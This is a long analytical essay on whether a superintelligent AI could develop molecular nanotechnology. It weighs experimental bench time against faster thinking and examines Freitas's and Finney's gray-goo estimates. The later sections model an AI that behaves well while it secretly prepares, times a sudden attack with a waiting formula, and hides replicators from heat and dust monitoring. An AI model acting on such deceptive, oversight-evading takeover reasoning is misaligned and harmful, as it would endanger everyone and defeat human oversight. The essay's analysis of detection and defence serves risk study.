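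The 93 percent success rate is the share of finished reactions that gave the right product. It excludes approaches in which the tool touched the silicon and took its carbon away again, because these changed nothing and the team tried again. A few such retries are acceptable if someone can inspect each step, but they take time.

Even a 93 percent success rate is far too low for a factory. At that rate, the chance of a thousand correct steps in a row is about one in 10³⁰. The silicon-removing tool's record of 163 successes without a failure is more encouraging, but its true failure rate could still be nearly 2 percent. Inspection and repair would help a great deal, as it did with the stray silicon atom, provided that tools can undo most mistakes.

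The gap in speed is even bigger. Placing each pair of carbon atoms takes several scans of the surface. At one pair a minute, which is probably generous for the present method, a future machine would take more than 160,000 years to build a one-micron cube of diamond. Drexler's arm would make about a million moves a second.

Cooling a tool from room temperature to 77 K cuts its shaking by about half, so the cold improves aim only modestly. On warmer surfaces, loose atoms also wander and stray gas reacts with exposed spots. A factory could stay cold to avoid these problems, but a machine that built copies of itself outdoors couldn't.

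### Software, designed proteins and molecules that copy themselves

Drexler has been working on design. In autumn 2024 he launched MSEP.one, free software for drawing and simulating molecular machines, hoping that volunteers would build a library of parts and eventually a complete factory design. Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Software* (2024), by a blogger who once hoped to help develop the technology, describes it as more professional than similar programs from twenty years earlier, though still more like work than play. The software handled only diamond-like designs at that point, and the blogger saw no clear path to the tools that would build them. A complete design would still answer the complaint that nobody has fitted all the necessary systems into one machine, but it wouldn't show that anyone could make the parts.

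Proteins are closer to practical use, because laboratories can already order and produce them. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed proteins from scratch that assemble into an axle inside a ring. The parts can turn only at random, as water molecules hit them. Unlike the rotor in ATP synthase, they have no motor and do no work. A prediction market cited by Bayesian Investor gave proteins a 51 percent chance of being the route to the first artificial assembler, and no other route more than 13 percent. The figure is a guess by interested amateurs, but it fits the experimental record reasonably well.

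Chemists have also made simple molecules that copy themselves. In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce, of the Scripps Research Institute in California, reported a pair of RNA enzymes that make each other, doubling in about an hour. Each enzyme only joins two halves that the chemists have already made and added to the tube, so the copying stops when the halves run out. This is real self-replication, but the chemists do almost all of the manufacturing, which a replicator outside the laboratory would have to do for itself.

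The Ottawa tools are at the opposite extreme, with some real manufacturing but no replication. A tool molecule has about fifty atoms in a three-dimensional cage, and chemists make it in ordinary glassware. The largest thing the tools have built is eighteen carbon atoms in nine flat pieces, so they cannot yet build another tool molecule, let alone Drexler's arm, which would have four million atoms.

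### The steps still missing

To get from these results to a replicator that lives in the open, someone would have to solve at least six problems:

1. Placement: tools would have to build upwards in three dimensions, on diamond or another strong solid, with several more elements than carbon.
2. Repetition: they would have to work through billions of steps with almost no uncorrected mistakes. Each tool now works once, and nobody has shown how to reload it in place.
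3. Parallel work: thousands of arms would have to work at the same time inside each machine, without a person checking the pictures.
4. Feedstock: the machine would have to make its own reactive building blocks from air, water and whatever else was around it. At present chemists make them in advance and lay them out in a vacuum.
5. Energy: it would have to collect its own power and keep its interior clean, without a laboratory's electricity, pumps and liquid helium.
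6. Self-copying: it would have to make every one of its own parts, including the tools and the controls, and put them together into another machine that could do the same.

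## Whether a much faster mind could skip most of the experiments

Human researchers working on these six problems would alternate between thinking and testing. A superintelligence would think much faster, but it would have to wait just as long for a vacuum chamber to pump down. How soon it could have molecular machines depends largely on how much bench time (time spent on physical experiments) developing them requires.

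Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they describe a three-hour trip to the grocery store, with two hours spent riding a horse there and back and one hour spent shopping. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because the shopping still takes an hour. They also think intelligence can shorten the hour in the shop, which titotal mostly doubts.

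### The arithmetic of bench time

Let *f* be the share of a programme that is bench time, and suppose that everything else runs *s* times faster. The whole programme then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/*f*. The table applies the formula to a programme that would take people 20 years.

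| Bench time as a share of the work | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 1% | 4.8 months | 10.5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 11 weeks | 8 days |

In the top row, the faster mind finishes only about seven weeks before the slower one. Moving down a row or two makes far more difference, so the dispute is mainly about *f* and whether a clever enough researcher can reduce it.

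The 20 years are only an illustration. Counting only bench time, titotal's guess of at least 60 years at the present rate of research would shrink to at least 18 years if bench work took 30 percent of the time, and to about seven months if it took 1 percent. But the guess is that long partly because so few people work on the problem. Years when nobody has the money to run an experiment are neither bench time nor thinking, and a well-supplied AI would not have to repeat them.

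Yudkowsky and Soares take the figure of 10,000 from the speed of computer hardware. A transistor can switch a billion times a second or more, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. If doing the work of one firing takes 1,000 switches in a row, the machine is still 10,000 times faster. A note to *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It) explains that this is not a prediction about simulating a whole neuron, and that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron's decision to fire. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what hardware permits, but not of how fast any particular AI will think or how many chips it will need. Unless bench time is already very small, though, a figure of 100 would lead to much the same conclusion.

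Chemical simulations complicate the formula. They already run at the speed of transistors, so a mind that thinks faster doesn't make them finish sooner. titotal says that good ones can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Like lab experiments, they therefore limit how much time faster thinking can save, unless the AI finds a better method or gets more computers.

### Calculating instead of testing

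If calculation could predict the result of every experiment, *f* would be zero. Physicists have known the equation that governs chemistry since 1926, but they can solve it exactly only for the simplest systems. titotal, who does such calculations professionally, explains that this is because every electron affects every other, so nobody can work out their positions separately. Recording the state of *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each direction takes about *K*^(3*N*) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, together have 28 electrons. With only ten grid points in each direction, recording their state would take about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

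Physicists use approximations instead, and the more accurate ones take more computing time. In titotal's example, a computer takes one minute to apply a simple approximation to 100 electrons and 100 minutes to apply a much better one. With 10,000 electrons, the simple method takes two years and the better one takes 19,000 years. Even the better method gets diamond's band gap, the range of forbidden energies that makes it an insulator, wrong by about 8 percent.

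This is a good argument against a mind that works out everything from first principles. It is weaker against a designer who can avoid structures that are hard to predict, as Drexler does by using stiff parts. Placing an atom also depends less on the band gap than on the difference in energy barrier between the right reaction and the wrong ones. At room temperature, an error of 5.7 kilojoules per mole in that difference changes the predicted failure rate tenfold. Chemists usually call a calculation accurate if its error is below about 4 kilojoules per mole, but an error of that size could still make the failure rate five times higher than predicted. A designer could use only reactions where the difference is large enough to tolerate such errors, but this would leave fewer usable reactions, and Smalley already thought there were very few.

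Machine learning has improved the outlook for calculation. In 2023 titotal wrote that learned models mostly imitated the standard approximations and inherited their errors, but that some researchers were trying to improve the approximations. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported such an improvement, a program called Skala. They trained it on much more computationally demanding calculations for small molecules, and it predicted the energy needed to pull such molecules apart into atoms to within about 4 kilojoules per mole. Here, computing replaced work that might otherwise have needed a laboratory. But a tool pressed against a surface involves hundreds of atoms, some with half-broken bonds, for which approximations tend to be least reliable.

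A calculation can also leave out something important. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb, lithium-7, would do nothing. Physicists had correctly calculated in 1946 that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere, so experts got one calculation right and the other badly wrong. A better mind might have thought to question the assumption about lithium-7, but somebody would still have had to measure how readily lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons. The diamond project's calculations likewise left out the problem of seeing the surface.

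### How thinking could shorten the bench work

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better mind, even without perfect calculation, would need fewer experiments and learn more from each. Past observations may already contain the answer, or a quick test may do the job of a slow one. Many rough tests run side by side can replace a few careful ones. If analysis takes little effort, a researcher can also combine several tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards. When only a few answers are plausible, the researcher may be able to build something that works whichever is right. GPS engineers did this when they equipped satellites to keep time with or without Einstein's correction.

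People already adjust how much they test to the time and money it takes. Programmers run unfinished software constantly because a failure loses them almost no time or money. Engineers who build space probes check everything they can beforehand and pack as many experiments as will fit into each probe. So *f* is partly a choice. But a space probe is built largely from parts that engineers have tested on the ground for decades, and molecular machines have no such stock of proven parts.

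The Human Genome Project is another of their examples. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, with better methods and equipment. This suggests that the project would have been very short if those methods had been available from the start. But inventing them was part of the work, and the whole project still took thirteen years.

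Yudkowsky and Soares's Einstein example is about learning more from existing data. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before, so a careful thinker had good reason to believe the theory before the eclipse observations of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares say that test came eight years after the theory, which is correct only if we count from an early prediction that Einstein published in 1911. He finished the theory less than four years before the test. The early prediction gave only half the true bending of starlight, and Einstein corrected it by thinking, without any eclipse measurements, which if anything helps their argument.

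Yudkowsky has made a much bolder claim, quoted in a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third video frame of a falling apple. titotal disputes this but points out that it hardly matters for nanotechnology, since any AI that can read the internet can look up the laws of physics. The designer of a molecular machine needs to know how particular arrangements of atoms behave, not a new law, and for most of the arrangements in Drexler's designs, nobody has made the equivalent of the old observations of Mercury.

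### AlphaFold and designed proteins

In Yudkowsky's version of the scenario from about 2014, the superintelligence began by working out how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of most natural proteins well by 2020, and it was nowhere near a superintelligence. He was right that an AI could do this, but he overestimated how capable it would have to be.

AlphaFold also weakens titotal's argument from the difficulty of computation. Computer scientists have proved that finding the best fold is intractable in general, even for very simplified protein models. AlphaFold succeeds anyway because it doesn't have to handle every conceivable chain. Natural proteins fold reliably, and many resemble one another. titotal argued that Yudkowsky's plan fails if any one step is impossible to compute. That is true of a fixed plan, but an AI could replace the difficult step with one that has a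 good enough approximate answer.

AlphaFold's strength came from decades of laboratory data, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. No comparable data exists for mechanosynthesis, so existing data would probably save a superintelligence far more work on proteins than on diamond.

A designer also can't tell from a protein's shape alone how fast it will work, what else it will stick to, or how it will behave among thousands of other molecules. titotal adds that a protein meant to respond to an electrical signal needs the right electrical properties, which are a separate problem. titotal wrote in 2023 that researchers used AlphaFold mainly to narrow down candidates before testing them.

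The share of designed proteins that work when made is a more direct measure of how much testing remains. Most published figures are for binders, proteins designed to bind to a chosen target. A few years ago, success rates below 1 percent were common. In 2023 David Baker's group reported that about 19 percent of the binders it designed with a program called RFdiffusion worked. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo had success rates between 9 and 88 percent on seven targets and failed completely on an eighth. Enzymes are harder to design because they have to guide a molecule through each stage of a reaction as well as hold it. Nielsen calls protein design the best existing example of designing biology from predictive models, though he mentions significant limits.

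This is evidence that better prediction can reduce bench time. At a success rate of 19 percent, a laboratory that tests twenty designs together has about a 98.5 percent chance that at least one works, provided the failures are independent. But if a machine needs fifty new parts and nobody tests any of them first, even an 88 percent chance of success for each part leaves only about a one in 600 chance that all fifty work, and they might still not work together.

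The AI would therefore want to test the parts before assembling them. It could test all fifty in parallel, which takes little longer than testing one. But it would have to get a tool working before it could test anything that only that tool could make. For a project with several generations of tools, the number of rounds of testing matters more than the total number of tests.

### Laboratories run by AI

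A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gives some idea of how long a round takes. They connected a language model to laboratory robots, under human supervision, and had it look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. According to *Will self driving robot labs replace biologists*, a summary of a news item in *Nature*, the system tested more than 30,000 conditions in six months and cut the cost by 40 percent compared with the previous record. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* reports six rounds, or about a month each.

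Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits the result to robots that worked around the clock and tested a hundred ideas at once, not to an AI smarter than scientists. His company sells laboratory services, so he has a reason to emphasise the laboratory. Still, the parallel testing that Yudkowsky and Soares describe clearly works, at least for improving an existing recipe.

These laboratories still need people. Researchers at Lila Sciences, another company that combines AI with automated experiments, find it more practical to have humans do some jobs, such as uncapping tubes, according to StationLM's *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Building something for the first time involves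 many of these tasks. titotal points out that people also have to order parts, wait for deliveries, repair equipment and find out why the last experiment failed, which may be because a careless colleague contaminated the samples. An AI could automate much of this once it had a suitable laboratory.

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a discovery that involved both very fast searching and ordinary laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that its model Claude found a new system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system has repeating patterns like those of CRISPR, which scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Scripps News reports that 950 agents, copies of Claude working on their own, searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 enzymes of one type and narrowed these to the 20 most interesting.

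Anthropic says that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis. If that means four weeks to three months, the agents were roughly 30 to 100 times faster. Much of the gain came from running 950 agents in parallel for 21 hours, which adds up to almost 20,000 hours of work. The pace dropped after that, and human scientists have not yet found out what the system does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company's statement that these scientists do all of the laboratory work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work in science is turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

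The discovery is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking the work. He thinks it more likely that the company's scientists guided the search more than the announcement suggests. The finding has not yet gone through peer review. If Mestre is right, the agents still seem to have searched the data very quickly, but the case would be weak evidence of what they could do without expert guidance.

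An AI with no laboratory of its own could hire one, since many companies make molecules or run tests for paying customers. It would still have to wait for staff to get to its experiments, run them and send back the results. These companies also sell only what they already know how to do. They can make proteins to order because biologists have made them for decades, but none of them offers to build three-dimensional machinery out of diamond one atom at a time.

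### How many rounds would it take?

If each round of experiments takes a month, the ten and a half weeks in the table leave time for only two. If Yudkowsky's older story required five generations of tools, and each took ten rounds to get right, the fifty rounds would take just over four years even if thinking took no time. At one day a round, they would take about seven weeks. Some experiments are that quick. A microscope like the one in Ottawa can attempt a reaction in minutes once everything is in place, but testing a new tool means waiting for chemists to make it.

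Most people who have estimated the overall effect of AI on science expect something between these extremes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. If the thinking takes almost no time, then by the formula, bench time would be about 10 percent of the original programme, after the AI has reduced it as far as it can. The same speed-up would shorten a 20-year programme to two years.

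Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, says he appears to agree that slow experiments and poor measuring tools are the main physical limits. It notes that biologists still don't know what hundreds of genes do in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe. Amodei's figure doesn't apply directly to molecular machines. Medicine needs long patient trials that a machine builder could skip, but biologists can start by studying organisms that already work.

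Drexler's view is harder to place on either side. In AI Prospects' *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that design is the main bottleneck and that AI will determine the pace of progress, which suggests a small *f*. But he also expects a long series of developments, from protein engineering through several more generations of materials and devices. Each generation would need at least one round of testing, and probably more, before the next could begin.

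The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expects superhuman AIs to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting to improve themselves and invent things faster than people can. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, quotes her and objects that almost nobody has worked out how difficult such technologies are. Epoch AI wants people to pick one technology, specify how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what equipment they have, and then estimate how long they would take to develop it. The estimate could assume AIs only as good as the best human experts, because if a billion of those could build molecular machines in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The only public example of such an estimate that Epoch AI could think of is about solar power.

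A comparable study of molecular machines would list the experiments, their required order and how long each takes. Without one, Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that testing would be fairly short is a guess, as they say themselves, and so is titotal's expectation that it would be very slow. The evidence from proteins favours Yudkowsky and Soares on the first steps, where data are plentiful and companies already do the work, but it favours titotal on the later steps, where the machines would have to build with hard materials that hardly anyone has experimented on.

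Needing years of experiments would not rule out the plan either, as long as nobody noticed them and no rival AI succeeded first. One reader made a similar point about simulation, replying to titotal that weeks or even months of it would not be much of an obstacle to an AI willing to wait.

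## Whether an attack could be sudden, worldwide and unnoticed

An AI that could wait for slow experiments could also delay attacking until it was almost sure to win, so Yudkowsky doesn't expect a war that people would see coming. In 2022 he wrote that losing to such an AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second". Whether people would get any warning depends on how the AI plans, how fast its machines could multiply, and what anyone could detect in the meantime. Freitas worked out many of the physical limits in 2000, but he mostly considered machines that consume the whole biosphere, which would be much easier to notice than machines that only have to kill people.

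### Why an attacker would wait

Suppose an AI wants people out of its way and has a 50 percent chance of succeeding today. If it tries and fails, people will probably shut it down and watch similar systems more closely. If it keeps behaving well, it can still try later, perhaps with better odds. For much the same reason, mutineers on a ship stay quiet until they have enough of the crew on their side.

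An attack that partly worked could be almost as bad for the AI as one that failed. If it killed 99 percent of people, about 80 million would survive, and they would know they had an enemy. Open preparations would also warn people. In the plan Yudkowsky describes, the machines therefore multiply and spread in secret and do no harm until they are everywhere, so people would learn of the attack too late to respond. Bostrom's scenario with hidden nanofactories works the same way.

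But waiting has risks of its own. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks now, *q* its chance if it attacks later, and *r* the risk that somebody stops it in the meantime. Waiting pays only if

(1 − *r*) × *q* > *p*

An AI with a 50 percent chance of winning today would do better to wait until it is nearly certain to win, even at a 40 percent risk that someone stops it first. If its chance today is 90 percent, it would do better to attack now if that risk is above 10 percent. An AI that expects people to find it out soon would do better to attack early even at poor odds, and people might survive such an attack and learn from it. The argument for a sudden attack is therefore strong only for an AI that can hide well or is already very likely to win.

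### What "the same second" assumes

Yudkowsky's image illustrates his claim that humans would lose to a better planner, which doesn't depend on the exact timing. If people need a day to organise a response, a good planner will try to leave them less than a day. A worldwide attack that took six hours would work nearly as well as one that took a second.

The planner has to be patient. Yudkowsky usually describes an AI with long-term goals, which could use the Earth's resources for billions of years after winning and so would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years. An AI that cared mainly about finishing a task this week would have less to gain by waiting.

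The AI also needs a comfortable lead over other AIs. If a rival with different goals is about to catch up, each month of waiting adds to *r*. Yudkowsky expects that two years after one developer has an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will have one too. That would limit how long the AI could wait, unless it could sabotage its rivals or make a deal with them.

Secrecy is probably the most demanding assumption, because the AI has to hide the research as well as the finished machines. If bench time made up 10 percent of a 20-year programme, the work would take about two years even for a very fast mind. The AI's chance of going unnoticed for those two years would be 79 percent if the risk of discovery were 1 percent a month, and 29 percent if it were 5 percent a month. A participant in the discussion *What if he just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?"* thought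 that building the facilities for research on that scale could easily take more than a year. Another replied that an AI might develop the technology only after it had taken over. It would then have no need for secrecy, but it would have taken over by some other method.

### How fast machines could eat the biosphere

The smallest free-living replicator Freitas thought plausible has two of Drexler's arms and a simple computer, and contains about 70 million atoms. Since an arm can place about a million atoms a second, he estimated that the machine could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If nothing slowed the machines down, it would take two to three hours for the descendants of one machine to contain as much carbon as all living things, depending on whether half-finished copies could start helping to build others.

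They couldn't spread that fast. Freitas assumed that they would travel at about 10 metres a second, the average speed of the wind. His table gives 30 days to cover the globe from one starting point, although travelling half the Earth's circumference at that speed would take 23 days. From a hundred starting points spaced evenly around the world, it would take about three days. Real winds would probably take longer to spread them, because winds blow mostly east and west, and air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres.

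Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. The Earth would warm up until it radiated this extra heat into space. If the machines release an energy *E* in their last doubling, and the surface is to get no hotter than *T*, that doubling must last at least

*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²*εσT*⁴ − *S*)

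where *R* is the Earth's radius, *ε* measures how well its surface radiates, *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and *S* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. With a rise of 4°C, the planet could shed about 10¹⁶ extra watts, some 500 times as much power as humanity uses. The last doubling would then take about 20 months. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought climatologists would notice a rise of that size at once. They routinely track much smaller changes, so they would probably notice sooner.

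The figure of 20 months could be too low or too high. It covers only the last doubling, and by Freitas's own method the earlier ones would add about another 20 months. But he also counted 100 megajoules for every kilogram of the biosphere, although the finished machines would weigh less than a quarter as much as the biosphere. Depending on which of these corrections one accepts, the slow case takes from about five months to a little over three years.

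Freitas worked through several other cases, with different sources of food and energy:

| Case | Food and energy | Pace | Sign that people could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating living things slowly | Living matter | 20 months for the last doubling | Warming of 4°C |
| Eating living things faster | Living matter | 7 months for the last 17 doublings | Average surface temperature of 27°C |
| Floating in the air | Air and sunlight | Dark sky after 2 days | Sunlight 1% weaker, 3.5 hours before darkness |
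| Living on the sea floor | Methane and dissolved carbon dioxide | No total given | Warmer deep water, once there are 20,000 tonnes of machines |
| Living on rock | Minerals and sunlight | 2.6 years to weigh as much as all living things | Machines in soil samples |

The airborne case is the closest to Yudkowsky's, because those machines need nothing from living things. Freitas calculated that their best size is about half a micron across. Only 1 percent of that volume is working machinery, and the rest is a graphite shield against ultraviolet light. The machines would have to be built almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because air contains very little of the silicon and sulphur in Drexler's designs. Freitas called this very difficult, though possible in theory.

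These machines would multiply exponentially until they began to shade one another, and after that their numbers would grow at a steady rate. The sky would go from slightly dim to dark in three and a half hours, which would give people little warning. Freitas hoped to get an earlier warning from dust monitors like those in computer chip factories, which can detect about ten particles per cubic metre. At that sensitivity, people would have about 14 hours of warning. But the monitors would have to distinguish the machines from ordinary dust, and even clean country air has about 20 million particles per cubic metre.

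### Finney's objections

Freitas concluded that people could detect every case he examined early enough to stop it. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised him for putting numbers into the debate but found this conclusion much less convincing. Finney thought the 20-month case made no sense, because it assumes replicators could eat the whole biosphere while trying to avoid notice. People would see forests and cities disappear long before they checked the global temperature.

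Finney also questioned the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had estimated it for systems whose designers weren't trying to save energy, whereas the designer of a stealthy machine would try very hard. Plants need only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months in the table would shrink to about three weeks. Drexler thought that 0.1 might be possible in theory, and Finney wrote that everything would then be over in minutes. Freitas's formula actually gives between five and six hours at the same surface temperature, which would still leave defenders little time to respond.

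Freitas made this choice because he didn't expect the first artificial machines to waste much less energy than enzymes, which have evolved for billions of years. That is a sensible guess about early human engineering, but a weaker guide to a superintelligence designing for stealth. Finney was right that a safety argument shouldn't depend on the attacker being wasteful.

Yudkowsky (2000) replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* and agreed with nearly everything Finney had written. He also raised the objection to heavy shielding that he and Soares would repeat in 2025. He suggested redoing the airborne calculation for machines that could survive 1,000 or 10,000 broken bonds. Such machines could be smaller and copy themselves faster.

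### Why a small population would give off too little heat to notice

Finney and Freitas were arguing about how long it would take to consume the biosphere, but an AI wouldn't need to do that to kill people. All the people on Earth weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-thousandth of Freitas's estimate for the biosphere, and the attacking machines wouldn't have to weigh as much as their victims. Nobody knows what mass of machines would be enough, because nobody has a design for one, but a tonne is a convenient amount to calculate with.

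It takes 58 doublings to get from one cubic micron of diamond to a tonne. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, making the tonne would use about as much energy as there is in 3,000 litres of petrol. How quickly the machines could collect that energy depends on sunlight. Suppose that each machine is a cube with sides of length *L* and density *ρ*, and gathers light on one face. If the sunlight averages *I* watts per square metre, the machine can use a fraction *η* of it, and building takes *E* joules per kilogram, then one copy takes

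*T* = *ρLE* / (*ηI*)

Sunlight at the ground averages around 200 watts per square metre over day and night. A one-micron diamond cube that used 10 percent of it would take nearly five hours to copy itself. Freitas estimated 3 to 15 hours for a slightly larger airborne machine. At five hours a copy, 58 doublings take twelve days.

In the last of those doublings, the whole population would use about 3 megawatts, the output of one large wind turbine. Setting off Freitas's 4°C alarm would take more than three billion times as much power. Solar-powered machines would add hardly any heat, because the ground would have turned most of the same light into heat anyway. Even his most sensitive heat test, on the sea floor, would miss a population smaller than 20,000 tonnes. Temperature readings would therefore not reveal a small hidden population.

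Raising the target from a tonne to a million tonnes would take 20 more doublings, or about four more days, and the machines would still produce thousands of times too little heat to trigger the 4°C alarm. But they would be hard to hide in one region. Laid out in a single layer to catch the light, they would cover about 290,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Italy. A tonne would cover 29 hectares, and nobody would see the machines if they were far apart.

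The machines would also need carbon. A cube of air about 170 metres on each side, or five million cubic metres, contains about a tonne of it, so carbon would limit how fast each machine could copy itself more than how many machines there could be. Freitas calculated that a machine with a radius of one micron would need about three and a half hours to collect enough carbon dioxide for a copy, about as long as it would need to collect enough energy in bright sun.

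On these figures, a population starting from one place would take longer to spread than to grow. It could reach a tonne in twelve days, but the wind would take three or four weeks to carry it around the world and perhaps a year to carry it evenly into both hemispheres. An AI could shorten this by starting in many places, but it would then need more helpers or equipment, any of which could give it away. The final attack in Yudkowsky's scenario could be sudden, but the hidden stage before it would probably last weeks or months.

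Freitas considered a deliberate attack of this kind, in which the machines first multiply as quietly as they can, then stop copying themselves and begin to destroy. He thought defenders should catch them in the first stage, and accepted that this would take far more surveillance than watching for heat.

### What could slow the machines or give them away

The twelve-day figure assumes that every copy works and no machine is lost. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of what a free-living replicator would need. It must make its own ingredients and parts, move, keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light, and carry its own instructions and a computer to read them. A machine meant for a hidden attack would also have to avoid detection, keep time and carry a weapon. All of these functions require space and energy, and they give each copy more ways to fail.

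Copying errors have a sharp threshold. A one-micron cube of diamond contains about 176 billion atoms. If one atom in a trillion ends up in the wrong place, about 84 percent of copies are perfect. At one in 100 billion, 17 percent are perfect. At one in 10 billion, only about two copies in a hundred million are perfect, and the population could hardly grow if every error were fatal. Many errors would probably be harmless, as in living cells, so the tolerable error rate is probably higher than these figures suggest. But the success rates in the Ottawa experiments are far too low to match any of these error rates.

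Once the machines are on the right side of that threshold, errors and losses only slow them down. Suppose that in each five-hour round some of the machines produce a working copy and some stop working or disappear. The difference between the two shares is the population's net gain:

| Net gain in each round | Time for one machine to become a tonne |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 days |
| 50% | 20 days |
| 10% | 12 weeks |
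| 1% | 2.2 years |
| 0% or less | Never |

Weather alone probably wouldn't stop the machines. Rain and settling remove most fine particles from the lower air in about a week, which would mean losing about 3 percent of the machines in each five-hour round of copying. That loss would hardly matter to a population that nearly doubled every round, and machines that landed in sunlight could go on copying themselves on the ground.

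Machines that entered people's bodies would also meet the immune system. Immune cells swallow foreign particles of about this size, even hard ones. Yudkowsky would answer that a strong machine could tear its way out, but that would cause damage before the planned moment of attack. Silica dust, which the body can't break down, survives inside the cells that swallow it and causes lasting inflammation that doctors can see on an X-ray. So a machine might well survive the immune system and still be detected because it made people ill.

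Air sampling is more promising than measuring heat, though also difficult. A tonne of one-micron machines spread evenly through the atmosphere would put about one in every 15 cubic metres, roughly 150 times too few for Freitas's dust monitors to detect. But a pump that drew in a cubic metre of air a minute would catch more than 90 of them in a day. They would be mixed with billions of ordinary particles, so somebody would have to examine the sample closely and realise that they were artificial. A single machine under an electron microscope might be enough to alert the world, since nothing in nature looks much like one, but at present nobody has a reason to search for them.

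A very large number of machines also makes it harder to keep an attack secret until a set time. A tonne of one-micron machines would contain almost 300 million billion of them. If one in a trillion acted too early, that would still be nearly 300,000 machines. They might go unnoticed if they were scattered evenly over the world. But if they failed for a shared reason, such as the same clock fault in a batch of copies, many could act in the same place. Large populations of bacteria contain rare mutants, and a designer would need very good error correction to prevent the same thing in machines. Yudkowsky would expect a superintelligence to foresee this problem, and it might, but it could hardly test the whole system at full size without risking discovery.

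### Defensive machines

Freitas expected defenders to have molecular machines of their own. He proposed filtering out the airborne replicators with a fleet carrying pieces of an extremely fine net, which would sink through the atmosphere. The fleet would weigh about 88,000 tonnes in total and launch from a million sites, roughly one for every town. It could sweep all the air on Earth in about 24 hours.

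By then the sky would already be dark if people had first noticed the replicators when they blocked 1 percent of the sunlight. Freitas replied that growth is no longer exponential after that point, which gives defenders a chance to catch up. He also thought a denser fleet could filter the air much faster. But if a sweep missed even one replicator in a million, the survivors could grow back to their former numbers in about eleven hours.

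To catch a hidden attack on living things, he proposed machines that would enter and inspect cells. Checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year would take some 10²¹ of them. Together they would fill about 1,000 cubic metres and use 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large power stations produce. For people, he imagined about a hundred billion monitors in each body, inspecting every cell once a day.

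Freitas gave three reasons why defenders should win. They can build up large numbers in advance, they don't have to spend energy on copying themselves, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than building one. If a defender takes a time *d* to find and disable one replicator, and the replicators take a time *τ* to copy themselves, the defenders can hold them in check with a total mass of about

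*M*(defenders) ≥ (*d*/*τ*) × *M*(replicators)

If defenders take ten seconds to find and destroy a machine that needs 100 seconds to copy itself, they need only a tenth of the attackers' mass. Freitas expected finding and destroying a replicator to be much faster than replication, but if the replicators were so scattered that finding each one took an hour, the defenders would need 36 times the attackers' mass. He conceded that once the attackers stop copying themselves and begin to destroy, only the advantage of preparation remains.

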